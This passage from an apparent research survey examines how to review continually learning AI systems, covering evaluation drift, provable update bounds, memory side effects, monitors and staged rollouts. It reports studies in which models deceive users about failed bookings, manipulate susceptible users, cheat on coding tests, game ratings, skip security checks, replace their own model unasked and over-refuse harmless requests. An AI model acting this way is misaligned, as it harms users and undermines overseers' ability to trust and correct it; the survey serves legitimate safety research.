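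These scenarios show that an old result may no longer hold, but not how soon that could happen. Barez refers to an evaluation's half-life but does not estimate it, and notes that continual learning at scale had not reached the leading models by January 2026. He wants evaluators to report how long they expect their results to stay valid. He also suggests drift bounds, which are measurable limits on how far a deployed model may move from its evaluated state, with automatic re-evaluation once the model exceeds them. Logs of what the model learned would help investigators reconstruct what went wrong.

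Barez also hopes that reviewers will one day inspect the network itself. If researchers knew, say, the 50 internal features that produce refusals, software could check them after every batch of updates and might detect damage before the model's answers changed. Such checks would suit a short review window. But current methods describe a fixed network, and nobody can yet reliably follow a feature through a million updates. Even if the refusal features remained intact, a new kind of harmful request might not activate them.

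### Testing a path instead of a version

Pacchiardi, Barez and colleagues propose evaluating the path along which a system changes. The system's full internal state has far too many dimensions for this, so they summarise it in a behavioural profile, much as psychologists describe people by their traits rather than their full histories. The profile covers capabilities, such as how far ahead the system can plan, and propensities, such as how readily it refuses requests or how honest it is. It leaves out particular facts the system has learned and the tools it has permission to use. A system with an unchanged profile could therefore still repeat a customer's billing record that it had memorised.

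As the system learns, its profile moves along a path. Evaluators would explore the possible paths before release in a sandbox, a closed environment in which the system really learns:

1. Many copies go through long series of sessions in parallel. Their inputs come from the evaluators' scripts, from simulated users who react to each answer, or from the system's own choices about what to do next.
2. After each output, the system receives feedback from a fixed rule, a simulated person or its own reflection, and updates itself as it would in use.
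3. At regular intervals, the evaluators suspend learning and measure the profile with benchmarks and red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Then learning resumes.
4. The evaluators record the state, the interactions that followed and the profile they measured next. These records serve as training data for a predictive monitor.

After release, the monitor uses the system's current state and upcoming inputs to forecast the resulting profile, for instance whether a dangerous capability will cross a threshold. It should also report its uncertainty and raise an alarm when the system's path becomes hard to predict or looks like the result of manipulation. Pacchiardi and colleagues rely mainly on the sandbox for ordinary use, which shows how often typical experience leads to bad outcomes. They rely more on the monitor against attackers.

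The plan would move much of the work to before release, when no five-hour deadline applies, but it would take a lot of compute for systems that update their weights. Six months of five-hour updates come to about 876 rounds. Simulated users can respond faster than real ones, but a sandbox path of that length would still need every round of training. There is also little evidence that the forecasts would work. The paper's one example of such a monitor predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as information accumulates within a session, while the weights stay fixed.

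### Why a clean record in the sandbox proves little

Forecasting assumes that similar systems with similar experiences end up similar. In a chaotic system they do not. A small difference δ between two states grows roughly as δe^(λt), where t is the number of updates and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, sets the speed of growth. If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, it lasts for

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

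updates. Because of the logarithm, better measurement buys little. If differences double every ten updates, measuring the initial state ten times more precisely extends the forecast by 33 updates, which is about a week at five hours each. Weather forecasters run into this limit even though they know the governing equations well. Randomness in the updates does not remove it, and users' reactions may either steady the system or make it less stable.

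Sandbox tests can also miss behaviour because a system may have several stable end states. Mathematicians call such a state an attractor, and the set of starting points that lead to it its basin. Sandbox runs that all start in one basin don't show what happens in the others. Suppose an assistant notes that a user dislikes warnings. It stops giving them, hears no complaint and takes the silence as confirmation. Another copy, whose user once thanked it for a warning, may settle into the opposite habit. Pacchiardi and colleagues think this kind of self-reinforcement is plausible both in stored memory, where old entries influence what the system retrieves, and in weight training.

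In both cases, finding the problem is much easier than ruling it out. Two nearly identical copies that drift far apart demonstrate sensitivity, and a single run that settles into an unknown end state shows that the state exists. To rule out either problem, reviewers would have to account for every state the system could reach, including states that no sandbox has visited. If 300 independent sandbox runs all end well, the rule of three implies that up to 1 per cent of such runs could still end badly. If a million users each had their own learning copy, that would be up to 10,000 people. The estimate also assumes that real users behave like the simulated ones, which an attacker would not.

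Nobody has established how chaotic commercial learning systems are, and Pacchiardi and colleagues treat both obstacles as empirical questions about particular designs. They ask developers to prefer designs that avoid these obstacles. Under a contractive update rule, for example, differences between copies shrink with each update instead of growing. What drives the system's learning also matters, but it involves a trade-off. A system that seeks out novelty visits more of its possible states but is more sensitive to small differences, while one that avoids surprises is steadier but may get stuck in a bad state.

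Two of their suggestions, gated adaptation and circuit-breakers, bear directly on review time. Gated adaptation stops a system from accumulating more experience than the monitor can reliably forecast. If forecasts held for 20 updates, a developer on a five-hour cycle would have to stop and re-evaluate after about four days. Circuit-breakers pause learning or roll it back when a monitor detects that the path of learning has become unpredictable or is heading somewhere the evaluators have not explored. Unlike a gate with a fixed limit, a circuit-breaker works only if the monitor detects the problem in time. Both measures are voluntary, and a company that adopts them gives up some of the speed that made continuous learning attractive.

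Pacchiardi and colleagues also respond to the objection that no general-purpose learner can avoid chaos and multiple end states. They say this may be true, but that only their proposed experiments can settle it. Another objection is that output filters are enough. Filters will still catch plainly harmful answers, but they may miss newly learned capabilities and tendencies, or catch them too late. A third is that developers already explore possible behaviours before release through fine-tuning and red-teaming. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that current practice doesn't cover the specific experience a deployed system will meet. A fourth is that thorough testing is already impossible because users build their own agents around a model, to which they reply that those agents need the same path-based testing.

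A final objection is that specialists in online learning already test their systems after every step. The paper's answer is that this is infeasible for general-purpose systems. That is convincing for assistants that learn separately from each user, but less so for a shared model like Cursor's.

Some tests stay meaningful as a system changes. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* recommends metamorphic testing, which checks whether a system treats equivalent cases alike without needing to know the right answer. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic law the same way by day and by night, even after the law changes. Such checks could run often, but according to the keynote, nobody has yet applied them to continual learning, and they would probably not be sufficient.

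### Updates that people can read and limit

A developer can also make later versions easier to vouch for by restricting what learning may change. The forum essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* favours this approach and contrasts bounded, readable updates with unbounded, opaque ones. When an agent's learning is stored as text, a filter can examine what the agent kept as well as what it was reading at the time. This matters if a malicious user feeds the agent harmful material one piece at a time, because pieces spread over many conversations are much harder to spot than harmful material in a fine-tuning dataset, which a company can screen all at once.

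An agent's accumulated memory makes it harder to audit, even when that memory is readable. Software can test today's models in thousands of invented scenarios, but an agent that has worked for months remembers its decisions, their results and what it concluded. Evaluators can probably invent a memory store of the same size, but according to the essay, they are unlikely to be able to simulate realistic chains of cause and effect within it. Regularly auditing live copies would take a lot of resources. Companies may therefore test without any simulated history and hope that the results carry over to agents with real histories. The essay expresses cautious optimism that this will be enough for text-based learning with tight enough bounds.

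The essay expresses the hope that AI companies will not release agents with unbounded learning to the general public. It considers the release of agents whose updates are both unbounded and opaque somewhat unlikely, particularly if readable methods prove good enough for most office work. This prediction is tentative, because developers of open-source models will probably release unbounded learners once the technique is widespread, and commercial companies will feel pressure to follow if those agents are much more capable. Some of the hardest work, such as cancer research, may also require unlimited changes to the weights.

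Companies might keep unbounded learners for internal use and a few trusted partners, and release snapshots to the public as often as they can complete thorough evaluations. Reviewers would again have time to test each public version before its release, however fast the learner changed. But the learner inside the company would still build each update on earlier ones that nobody had fully reviewed.

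The essay also lists benefits of continual learning. Readable memories give monitors an overview of what an agent knows, in addition to its reasoning at any one moment. An agent that remembers its past actions can explain them better, if it is honest. And when an agent misbehaves in a new situation, its developer could quickly retrain it, which might be more robust than adding another line to its instructions. A long review window would reduce this last benefit, because a repair has to wait for review like any other update. The essay also notes that techniques for learning new skills may not work as well for correcting behaviour.

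Readable memories carry a risk too, because an agent that keeps everything it has learned in text files can spread a bad habit by copying the files, without anyone stealing the model's weights. The essay still treats opaque memories shared between many copies as the greater danger.

### Guarantees about the weights

Another line of research tries to prove in advance that an update cannot break a stated requirement. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a region T around the current weights such that

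E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every set of weights θ′ in T.

Here φ measures failure on an example x with correct answer y, E is the average over the data for a known task, and δ is the largest acceptable failure. In the experiments, φ is one minus the accuracy. Any update that stays inside T meets the requirement, whatever data or training method produced it. If training produces weights outside T, software moves them back to the edge of the region.

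Finding the largest possible region is intractable, so the researchers settle for a box, which gives every weight a lower and an upper limit. They pass these ranges through the network layer by layer to bound the worst output that any weights in the box could produce. An optimiser then enlarges the box while keeping this worst case acceptable. Developers have only a sample of the task's data, so the proof holds with a chosen probability and needs a safety allowance. At 95 per cent confidence, the paper's formula gives an allowance of 3.9 percentage points of accuracy for 1,000 test examples and 1.2 points for 10,000.

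This method suits a short review window because the heavy computation happens before the update exists, and software then only has to compare each weight with its limits. But researchers can apply it only to small networks. The network with the most freedom to update has two convolutional layers of eight channels each and recognises handwritten digits. With ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, and with language models from OpenAI and other companies, the researchers freeze the main network and update only a small classifier at the end. The calculated ranges become looser with every layer, so the early layers of a deep network can have almost no room to change.

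The guarantee also doesn't cover inputs unlike the sampled data, performance on the new task, or behaviour that nobody has expressed as a score. A hate-speech classifier could keep its guaranteed average accuracy and still get worse for speakers of one dialect.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, work with much larger language models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, but prove something different. Developers often compress a model by rounding each weight to one of 16 levels. Each level stands for a small interval of values, called a cell, and the new method moves weights only within their cells:

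W = Ŵ + M ⊙ tanh(s·BAᵀ).

Ŵ is the matrix of rounded weights, M gives each weight's distance to the nearer wall of its cell, A and B are the matrices that training adjusts, s is a fixed number, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, training cannot push a weight out of its cell, and rounding the updated weights on the original scales returns the released file bit for bit. The proof assumes that the developer keeps those scales fixed and stores the new weights precisely enough. The result held in nearly every test, but in two long sequences, one weight out of 1.4 billion crossed its wall at the sixth update.

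The practical benefit is that deleting the separate update file restores the tested model exactly. The proof does not cover what the updated model does, and Liu and colleagues say that auditors must run their behavioural tests again. Limiting how far the weights move is a poor way to limit how much behaviour changes. In one run, where training had already gone wrong, the researchers clipped the update into the cells. This put every weight within its limits, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 2.1 million, compared with less than 30 for the original 1.7-billion-parameter model. A sequence of six successful updates to an 8-billion-parameter model also lowered its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by 13.7 points.

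### Guarantees about where behaviour changes

Behaviour is what Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, set out to limit. Their starting point is that regulators in the European Union and the United States accept some changes that a developer has declared in advance, which presupposes evidence that an update changed only what it was meant to change. Before training, the developer declares the set of inputs E that the update should affect, and publishes a digital fingerprint of the declaration so that nobody can redraw it later. The leakage is then

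λ = P(the old and new models decide differently | the input is outside E).

The developer can measure leakage by comparing both models' decisions on the same traffic, without knowing the correct answers. If the models agree every time, 451 inputs outside E are enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that leakage is at most 2 per cent. A service with 100,000 relevant requests a day collects that many in under seven minutes. The developer can also check the result continuously and stop as soon as there is enough evidence, although stopping this way would invalidate an ordinary test.

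Updates trained in the usual way failed even a 5 per cent limit in most of the experiments. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions changed 9.9 per cent of its decisions on other subjects, and only a third of all its changed decisions were medical. On the other subjects, 7.7 per cent of decisions switched between right and wrong, but accuracy rose by 1.1 points, so a conventional test would have shown no problem. Usama and Qadir then added a training penalty for departing from the old model's decisions. Leakage fell to between 1.4 and 3.3 per cent, depending on the strength of the penalty, but part of the small medical gain was lost. With this method, most of the updates tried on models of up to 72 billion parameters met the 5 per cent limit, usually after a few hundred to a few thousand inputs.

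These results also suggest how to define the drift bounds that Barez asks for. Across 256 trained variants, leakage had a rank correlation of 0.94 with how far the model's output probabilities had shifted on inputs outside E. A developer can measure that shift during training and discard candidates that exceed a set limit before the review window opens.

The certificates do not last long when updates are continuous. The guaranteed limit on total drift is the sum of the limits for each update. At 5 per cent per update, it reaches 100 per cent after 20 updates, or about four days at five hours per update. Actual drift in the experiments was lower. After four updates with the penalty, two models had changed 4.3 and 5.8 per cent of their decisions outside all the declared areas, while the summed limits were 12.0 and 17.6 per cent. If one check's results are used to choose which model goes forward,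 the next check also needs fresh traffic or a stricter standard.

The method works for multiple-choice questions and similar decisions but not for open-ended chat. Processing the same requests in different batches changed the substance of 11 to 21 per cent of an unchanged model's chat responses, and no update earned a certificate for chat. Even in multiple-choice tests, this numerical noise altered 0.7 to 0.95 per cent of decisions. No certificate on raw decisions can set a limit below that level, which is hundreds of times higher than the harm rate of 1 in 100,000 that a reviewer may care about. An update can also stay within an average limit while changing every answer on a small group of inputs.

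### How much review a guarantee can save

Over a long run of updates, proof has a theoretical advantage over testing. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, compares a gate that classifies updates as safe or unsafe with one that accepts only updates it can prove safe. Suppose that the scores of safe and unsafe updates follow bell curves one standard deviation apart. The best possible classifier then accepts safe updates with probability

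Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + 1),

where δ is the probability of accepting an unsafe one and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If δ may add up to no more than 1 over a million updates, the classifier can accept at most about 87 safe updates. A gate that proves safety and recognises half of the safe updates could accept about 500,000. Applied to the 1,752 updates in a year of five-hour cycles, the same allowance would let a classifier accept only 1.2 per cent of the safe ones.

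However, the calculation treats the distance between the two curves as fixed, and a longer review is one way to increase it. If the curves were three standard deviations apart instead of one, the five-hour gate could accept 40 per cent of safe updates. The result therefore supports more informative tests as well as proofs. Proofs are also hard to obtain. Scrivens's own gate accepted 35 per cent of safe updates to a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and even there the proof depended on estimated constants.

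*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, in general, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject every other change, because a candidate's behaviour may depend on the gate's decision. Guarantees are possible if each evaluation has a fixed limit and the list of candidates is finite, as in any actual release process, but they then cover only the score in that limited evaluation.

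A guarantee can therefore narrow what people have to review, but they still need time to review the rest. It helps most where the developer can write down the requirement before the update exists. A proof that an image classifier's accuracy stays above a limit could save much of the routine retesting. Nobody has a comparable proof for a chatbot, and one wouldn't cover a new capability that nobody thought to specify. Exact rollback makes a mistaken approval easier to reverse in both kinds of system, but somebody still has to discover the mistake.

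## Laboratory experiments on the side effects of updates

A release gate can test only for faults that somebody has thought of, so developers need to know what updates tend to break. Researchers study this by updating a system in the laboratory and comparing it with the original on tasks unrelated to the update. Some side effects are large enough to show up in a few minutes of testing. Others appear only with certain users or in certain situations, so a quick test that doesn't include those cases will miss them.

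### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, can weaken a chatbot's refusals even when every example is harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found the same with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, open models of about 7 billion parameters, which complied with more harmful requests after training on mathematics problems, judging the tone of film reviews, or code.

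*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) lists two possible explanations for why further training can undo safety training: safety training is brittle, and the original model resists it. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites evidence for a third, that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer by teaching the model to open with a refusal. If so, any training that changes how answers begin could undo the safety training.

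Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect over several updates. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code completion, German-language summarisation and science questions, with 5,000 examples of each, in all six possible orders. After each update, they gave the model 240 harmful requests and used a classifier to judge the answers. All 12 sequences ended with more harmful answers than the original model gave. On average, Mistral's compliance rose from 52.1 to 68.7 per cent and Llama's from 5.8 to 33.5 per cent.

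A quick check would have caught most of this. The original Llama model complied with 14 of the 240 requests, compared with 73 after one update on code and 69 after one on summarisation. After one update on science questions it complied with only 25, an increase that falls just short of significance at the 5 per cent level in a standard two-proportion test. The same science training raised compliance far more when it was the last of three updates, from 30 to 48 per cent on average, so a developer who had tested it only on the original model would have underestimated its effect.

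Whether an update looks like an improvement also depends on which earlier version it is compared with. In one sequence, Mistral's compliance was 72.9 per cent after the second update and 57.9 per cent after the third. The model after the third update was much better than the version before it, but still worse than the original.

### Gradual and sudden decline

When training changes the weights, decline is usually gradual, though not always steady. Guo and colleagues updated Llama-2-7B five times, on medicine, law, code, finance and science. Its safety score, which combines refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias, fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after the first update, then to 61.5, 43.6, 32.7 and 24.9. The order of the first three subjects hardly mattered, with scores after the third update between 40.5 and 44.9. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, by contrast, Llama's final compliance ranged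 from 19.6 to 52.1 per cent depending on the order. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so a developer cannot assume that order is unimportant.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured safety more often. They let 7-billion-parameter models train themselves for 200 steps on coding tasks the models had invented, and tested their responses to harmful requests every ten steps. Safety declined steadily, even though the generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. But the published curves are smoothed, which could hide small jumps.

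Stored memory can fail more suddenly. In another of their experiments, a customer-service agent kept a record of its actions and the ratings it received, while its weights stayed fixed. Its behaviour was stable for 50 rounds, then collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. This appears from the log to be a clear cause of the collapse, though the size of the collapse is uncertain because each test used only ten queries. Reviewers have several chances to notice a gradual decline, but a single bad entry gives no such warning, so it has to be checked before the agent uses it.

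A model can go through a series of updates without damage to its other abilities. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, using a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. Scores rose on all ten benchmarks, and the average went from 61.6 to 69.9. But these benchmarks tested capability, and a model can score well on capability while becoming less safe. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, models with very different refusal rates scored almost the same on the tasks they had learned.

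All these figures come from fairly small models. The weight experiments with separate tasks also involve only three to five updates, each with thousands of examples, so they can't show how hundreds of smaller updates would add up. Results also vary between models. The same three kinds of training raised the compliance of Google's Gemma-2-9B from 2.1 to only 8.5 per cent on average. Larger models are not necessarily safer. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that the tendency to revert after safety training grows with model size.

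### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of insecure code and found that the models also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. A check limited to coding would have found the insecure code but missed the misbehavior on other subjects. A varied set of ordinary questions could reveal the wider problem quickly, if reviewers saw a reason to ask them after a coding update.

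Shao and colleagues point out that Betley and colleagues deliberately chose insecure examples. Screening the training data would therefore have been a better safeguard than testing the finished model. Screening is harder when the data come from use of the system. A coding assistant that learns from the edits its users keep could train on insecure code that nobody selected, though not necessarily enough of it to cause broader misbehaviour.

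A change learned from a few tasks can also persist after those tasks are gone. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system that revises its own instructions. Some of its practice tasks involved websites with security certificates that did not come from a recognised authority. To complete them, the system added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean data. A security test of the generated code would have caught the change, which would have raised the system's score if reviewers had measured only task success.

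### Harm to a small group of users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model learns when it trains on its users' ratings. They had Llama-3-8B talk to simulated users who gave positive or negative feedback, trained it on the results, and repeated the cycle. In one setting, a booking tool failed, but the user could not see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users rated honest reports poorly. Such behaviour was almost absent in the original model but appeared within a few rounds of training.

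The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the users susceptible. In therapy-like conversations, these users gave good ratings when the model encouraged a harmful wish, such as taking drugs. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, whereas the other users seemed independent. The model learned to use these cues to encourage the susceptible users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

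A quick check could easily miss a model that misleads only susceptible users. Even if the model misled every one of them, harmful answers would make up only 2 per cent of the total. A random sample of 200 conversations would include about four such users, and a test set without personal backgrounds might include none. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored no worse than before training. A reviewer could instead ask the model the same questions as different invented users and compare the answers. This takes little time, but the reviewer has to guess which kinds of user to invent.

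Language models played the users in the experiment, and the researchers designed their feedback, so the results do not show how many real people would reward harmful advice. The argument requires only that a small minority would, and OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update shows that training on user feedback can go wrong in a real product.

Shao and colleagues later found that ratings can mislead a model without any training. They gave seven leading models of 2025 a record of past actions and customer feedback, followed by a new request. In 40 test cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, the models responded unsafely 71.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with zero without the record. In one case, a medical assistant whose reassuring answers had earned good ratings told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The researchers wrote these records to include a misleading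 pattern, so the figure measures how easily such a pattern misleads a model, not how often one arises in practice.

### Stored lessons applied in the wrong place

The clearest evidence about current models and stored memory comes from *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked Claude models to do minor chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the model wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers then loaded the notes into new sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing where a company's payments go. Models with no notes acted without the necessary check in less than 1 per cent of cases. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66 to 81 per cent of cases and Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58 per cent, depending on the type of task.

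Notes from other harmless sessions had similar effects:

- After users had asked for kindness following a painful event, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem to a better one in 55 per cent of cases, up from 21 per cent.
- After users had complained that uncritical feedback had hurt them, Opus 4.7 found false flaws in about 60 per cent of sound arguments, up from about 1 per cent.
- After ten sessions of correctly updating outdated software tests, Opus 4.8 cheated on 74 per cent of coding tasks designed to detect cheating, up from 29 per cent. The newer Fable 5 was barely affected.

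Reading such notes helps reviewers less than one might expect. A model rated 93 per cent of 599 permission notes as broader than the user's instruction, but a note's breadth did not consistently predict how much harm it would do. When the same two models were given the original conversation instead of a note, they still took unsafe actions in 10 to 60 per cent of cases. Even an accurate record can therefore lead to unsafe behaviour, so reviewers have to test how the system behaves with the memory loaded.

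Testing behaviour also requires the right tasks. Repeating the original chore would have shown the agent working faster and causing no harm. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) suggests testing each new lesson more broadly, on four groups of cases: the original episode, similar tasks, tasks that look similar but call for something else, and tasks the agent could already do. Many lessons improved results on similar tasks but worsened them on the lookalikes. When software kept lessons just because they helped with the original episode, errors built up. A later analysis found that narrowing when a lesson applies could repair many of the lessons that were both useful and harmful.

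These experiments are better evidence of what side effects can occur than of how often they do. Liang and colleagues deliberately chose later tasks to which the lesson did not apply, and always loaded the memory. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) went further, using software to search for task sequences in which a self-updating assistant failed but a frozen copy did not. In the 720 tests selected this way, the updating assistants failed 43.9 per cent of the time and the frozen ones never did. Across all 3,435 attempts made during the search, the updating assistants failed 32 per cent of the time and the frozen ones 24 per cent. The updates also helped the assistants complete more tasks, so they would probably have passed a review that measured only usefulness.

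*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) ran agents with and without memory on the same streams of emails and found more safety violations with memory. But the number of violations over time also depends on which emails arrive. To isolate the effect of accumulated memory, the researchers saved copies of the memory at different points and tested each copy on the same fixed set of cases. A developer could test a model's checkpoints in the same way.

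### How update methods differ

The update method affects which faults a reviewer should look for. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on one model, Qwen3-8B, and found that none was consistently the best.

When the model had to learn three unrelated subjects in turn, methods that rewrote its instructions produced quick gains that were soon lost. With one of them, GEPA, the model improved by almost 40 per cent on financial questions, then lost nearly all of that gain after moving on to biology. Only SDFT, a method in which each new version also learns to imitate the previous one, left the model at or above its starting level in all three subjects.

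The results were different when facts changed. The researchers used successive snapshots of Wikipedia to test whether the model could learn new facts without losing those that were still true. With SDFT, the model's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 after the first snapshot to 0.15 after the third. GRPO, which trains a model using rewards for its own answers, did best among the methods that change the model's weights. But GRPO worked poorly with noisy rewards. When it was used to train the model to predict from annual reports whether share prices would rise, the model became less accurate on both past and future years.

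That weakness matters for products that learn from users, whose reactions are also an unreliable signal of quality. A quick check could catch the forgetting in these experiments if its test set included questions from every earlier subject. Errors from a noisy reward are harder to detect in time. In the share-price task, for example, the correct answer was available only after 30 days. The comparison covers one model with its reasoning mode turned off, so the ranking could change for larger models.

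### Adding safety examples to each update

One remedy is to include safety examples in every round of training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 to each set of 5,000 task examples: 350 harmful requests paired with refusals and 150 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. After three updates, Mistral complied with 1.0 per cent of harmful requests, down from 52.1 per cent for the original model. But it also refused 66.4 per cent of harmless requests that looked suspicious, up from 13.0 per cent.

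Training the model to imitate its original outputs on the same 500 examples had milder effects and largely preserved the original behaviour, including its faults, with 46.7 per cent compliance and 18.1 per cent unnecessary refusals. A check needs to measure both kinds of error, since the model that refused too much would have scored nearly perfectly on a test with only harmful requests.

The same study casts doubt on Barez's hope that reviewers could monitor refusals inside the network. Researchers can summarise part of the refusal mechanism as a direction in the network's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In Mistral, unprotected training and training on supplied refusals rotated this direction by almost the same amount, but the unprotected model complied with about 70 per cent of harmful requests and the model trained on refusals with 1 per cent. An alarm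 based on the size of the rotation could not have distinguished the two models.

Guo and colleagues had less success with safety examples, which made up 10 per cent of their training data. Their own method, SafeAnchor, finds the directions of weight change that most affect safety and removes most of each training step's movement along them. It also penalises changes in the model's answers to safety-related prompts. After each update, software tests the model with 200 harmful requests, which takes about five minutes. If refusals have fallen more than 5 per cent below the original level, the model gets a short round of safety training.

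| Safety score of Llama-2-7B | No protection | 10% safety examples | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| After medicine | 78.3 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
| After law | 61.5 | 73.8 | 87.1 |
| After code | 43.6 | 64.8 | 85.2 |
| After finance | 32.7 | 57.2 | 83.4 |
| After science | 24.9 | 50.9 | 81.6 |

Most of the benefit came from restricting the training. The check and repair added only 1.5 points after three updates. Even with full protection, the score fell by about two points per update. The check covers only refusals, not truthfulness or bias, which also count towards the score.

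Safety training can also make a check less informative. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety data into their training on user feedback, the model scored better on safety tests but its manipulation fell only slightly. A developer who trains on examples similar to the gate's tests may therefore improve the model's scores more than its behaviour. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

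Shao and colleagues could only partly repair the damage in their experiments. Further safety training raised one self-trained model's rate of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level. A coding agent's refusal rate had dropped from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent after it stored lessons from three rounds of programming tasks. Telling the agent to treat those lessons as references rather than rules raised the rate only to 66.9 per cent. There is little evidence on whether repairs last. Pu and colleagues cite another survey that found few tests of repairs across successive versions.

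### Changing memory while the model stays fixed

The experiments with stored memory suggest that a system should be slow to rely on a new lesson. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a guardrail, a program that decides whether to allow or block an AI agent's actions. The underlying model never changes. At the end of each simulated day, the system receives corrections for its mistakes and turns them into written rules. The system is tested on the same held-out cases after every update.

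A new general rule does not take effect at once. The system counts how many cases support it (s) and how many contradict it (c), and uses the rule only if

Q₀.₀₅[Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)] ≥ 0.55.

The left side is a cautious estimate of the rule's accuracy. Given the evidence so far, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true accuracy is at least that high. A rule with no contradictions needs five supporting cases to pass, and one with a single contradiction needs about seven. The length of the review window therefore depends on the evidence instead of a fixed number of hours. A rule about a common situation might pass within a day, while one about a rare situation could wait for months.

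On three benchmarks, the average F1 score, which accounts for both missed dangers and needless blocks, rose from 0.818 to 0.962 over five to ten simulated days. When the researchers reversed 20 per cent of the corrections at random, the score reached 0.917 with the waiting rule and 0.854 without it. These are good results for a method that needs no retraining, but the errors were independent. Real users may share a misconception or submit false reports together, and five matching reports would then be much weaker evidence. The system also doesn't apply the waiting rule to narrow rules for situations where similar cases need different decisions. It shows these to the model immediately, with the evidence for and against them.

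Other safeguards monitor the agent rather than its memory. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning before the agent acts. In tests with one model, Kimi K2.5, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It worked best on faults in the agent's instructions or memory, where it prevented about 90 per cent of the harm. It prevented only 55 per cent when the fault was in a tool the agent wrote for itself, because the agent's reasoning could look harmless even when the tool caused harm. One such tool removed private details only on request, so an agent could expose them by using it normally.

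Keeping the base model fixed also depends on restricting who can change it. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes an experiment in which an agent doing routine maintenance replaced its own model without being asked to.

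## Staged rollouts, user holdouts and rollback in live services

Because laboratory tests miss some faults, online services usually also try a candidate on live traffic before releasing it to everyone. They start with trials that users never see, then release the candidate in stages. Later steps reveal faults that are rarer or slower to appear, but they take longer. A service that updates every five hours will have produced many more candidates before the first one completes every step.

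### Trials on copied traffic

In a shadow trial, the service sends the candidate version a copy of each live request and stores its answers, while users see only the current version's answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical guide, places this step after tests on held-out cases and in simulators, and before any release to users. Crashes, slow answers and unnecessary refusals show up within minutes or hours, because every request yields a pair of answers to compare. Answering each request twice takes extra computing. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests shadow trials for high-risk uses in clinical software, where staff can judge the answers before they affect a patient.

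Users don't see the candidate's answers in a shadow trial, so the trial can't show whether those answers would mislead or annoy them. Shadow trials are also hard to run with agents. If the candidate tries to send an email, the service must not send it, so no one can observe what would have happened next.

OpenAI uses past conversations in a similar way. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the candidate model write the next answer. Software searches the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour and counts the known kinds to forecast how often they will occur in real use. Counting them again in real traffic after release shows how accurate the forecast was.

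OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. Where the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 92 per cent of cases. The figure for the same categories was 54 per cent with OpenAI's usual test prompts, which it chooses because they caused trouble before. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but one was off by a factor of 21. That forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search, and it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the real rate was 35.2.

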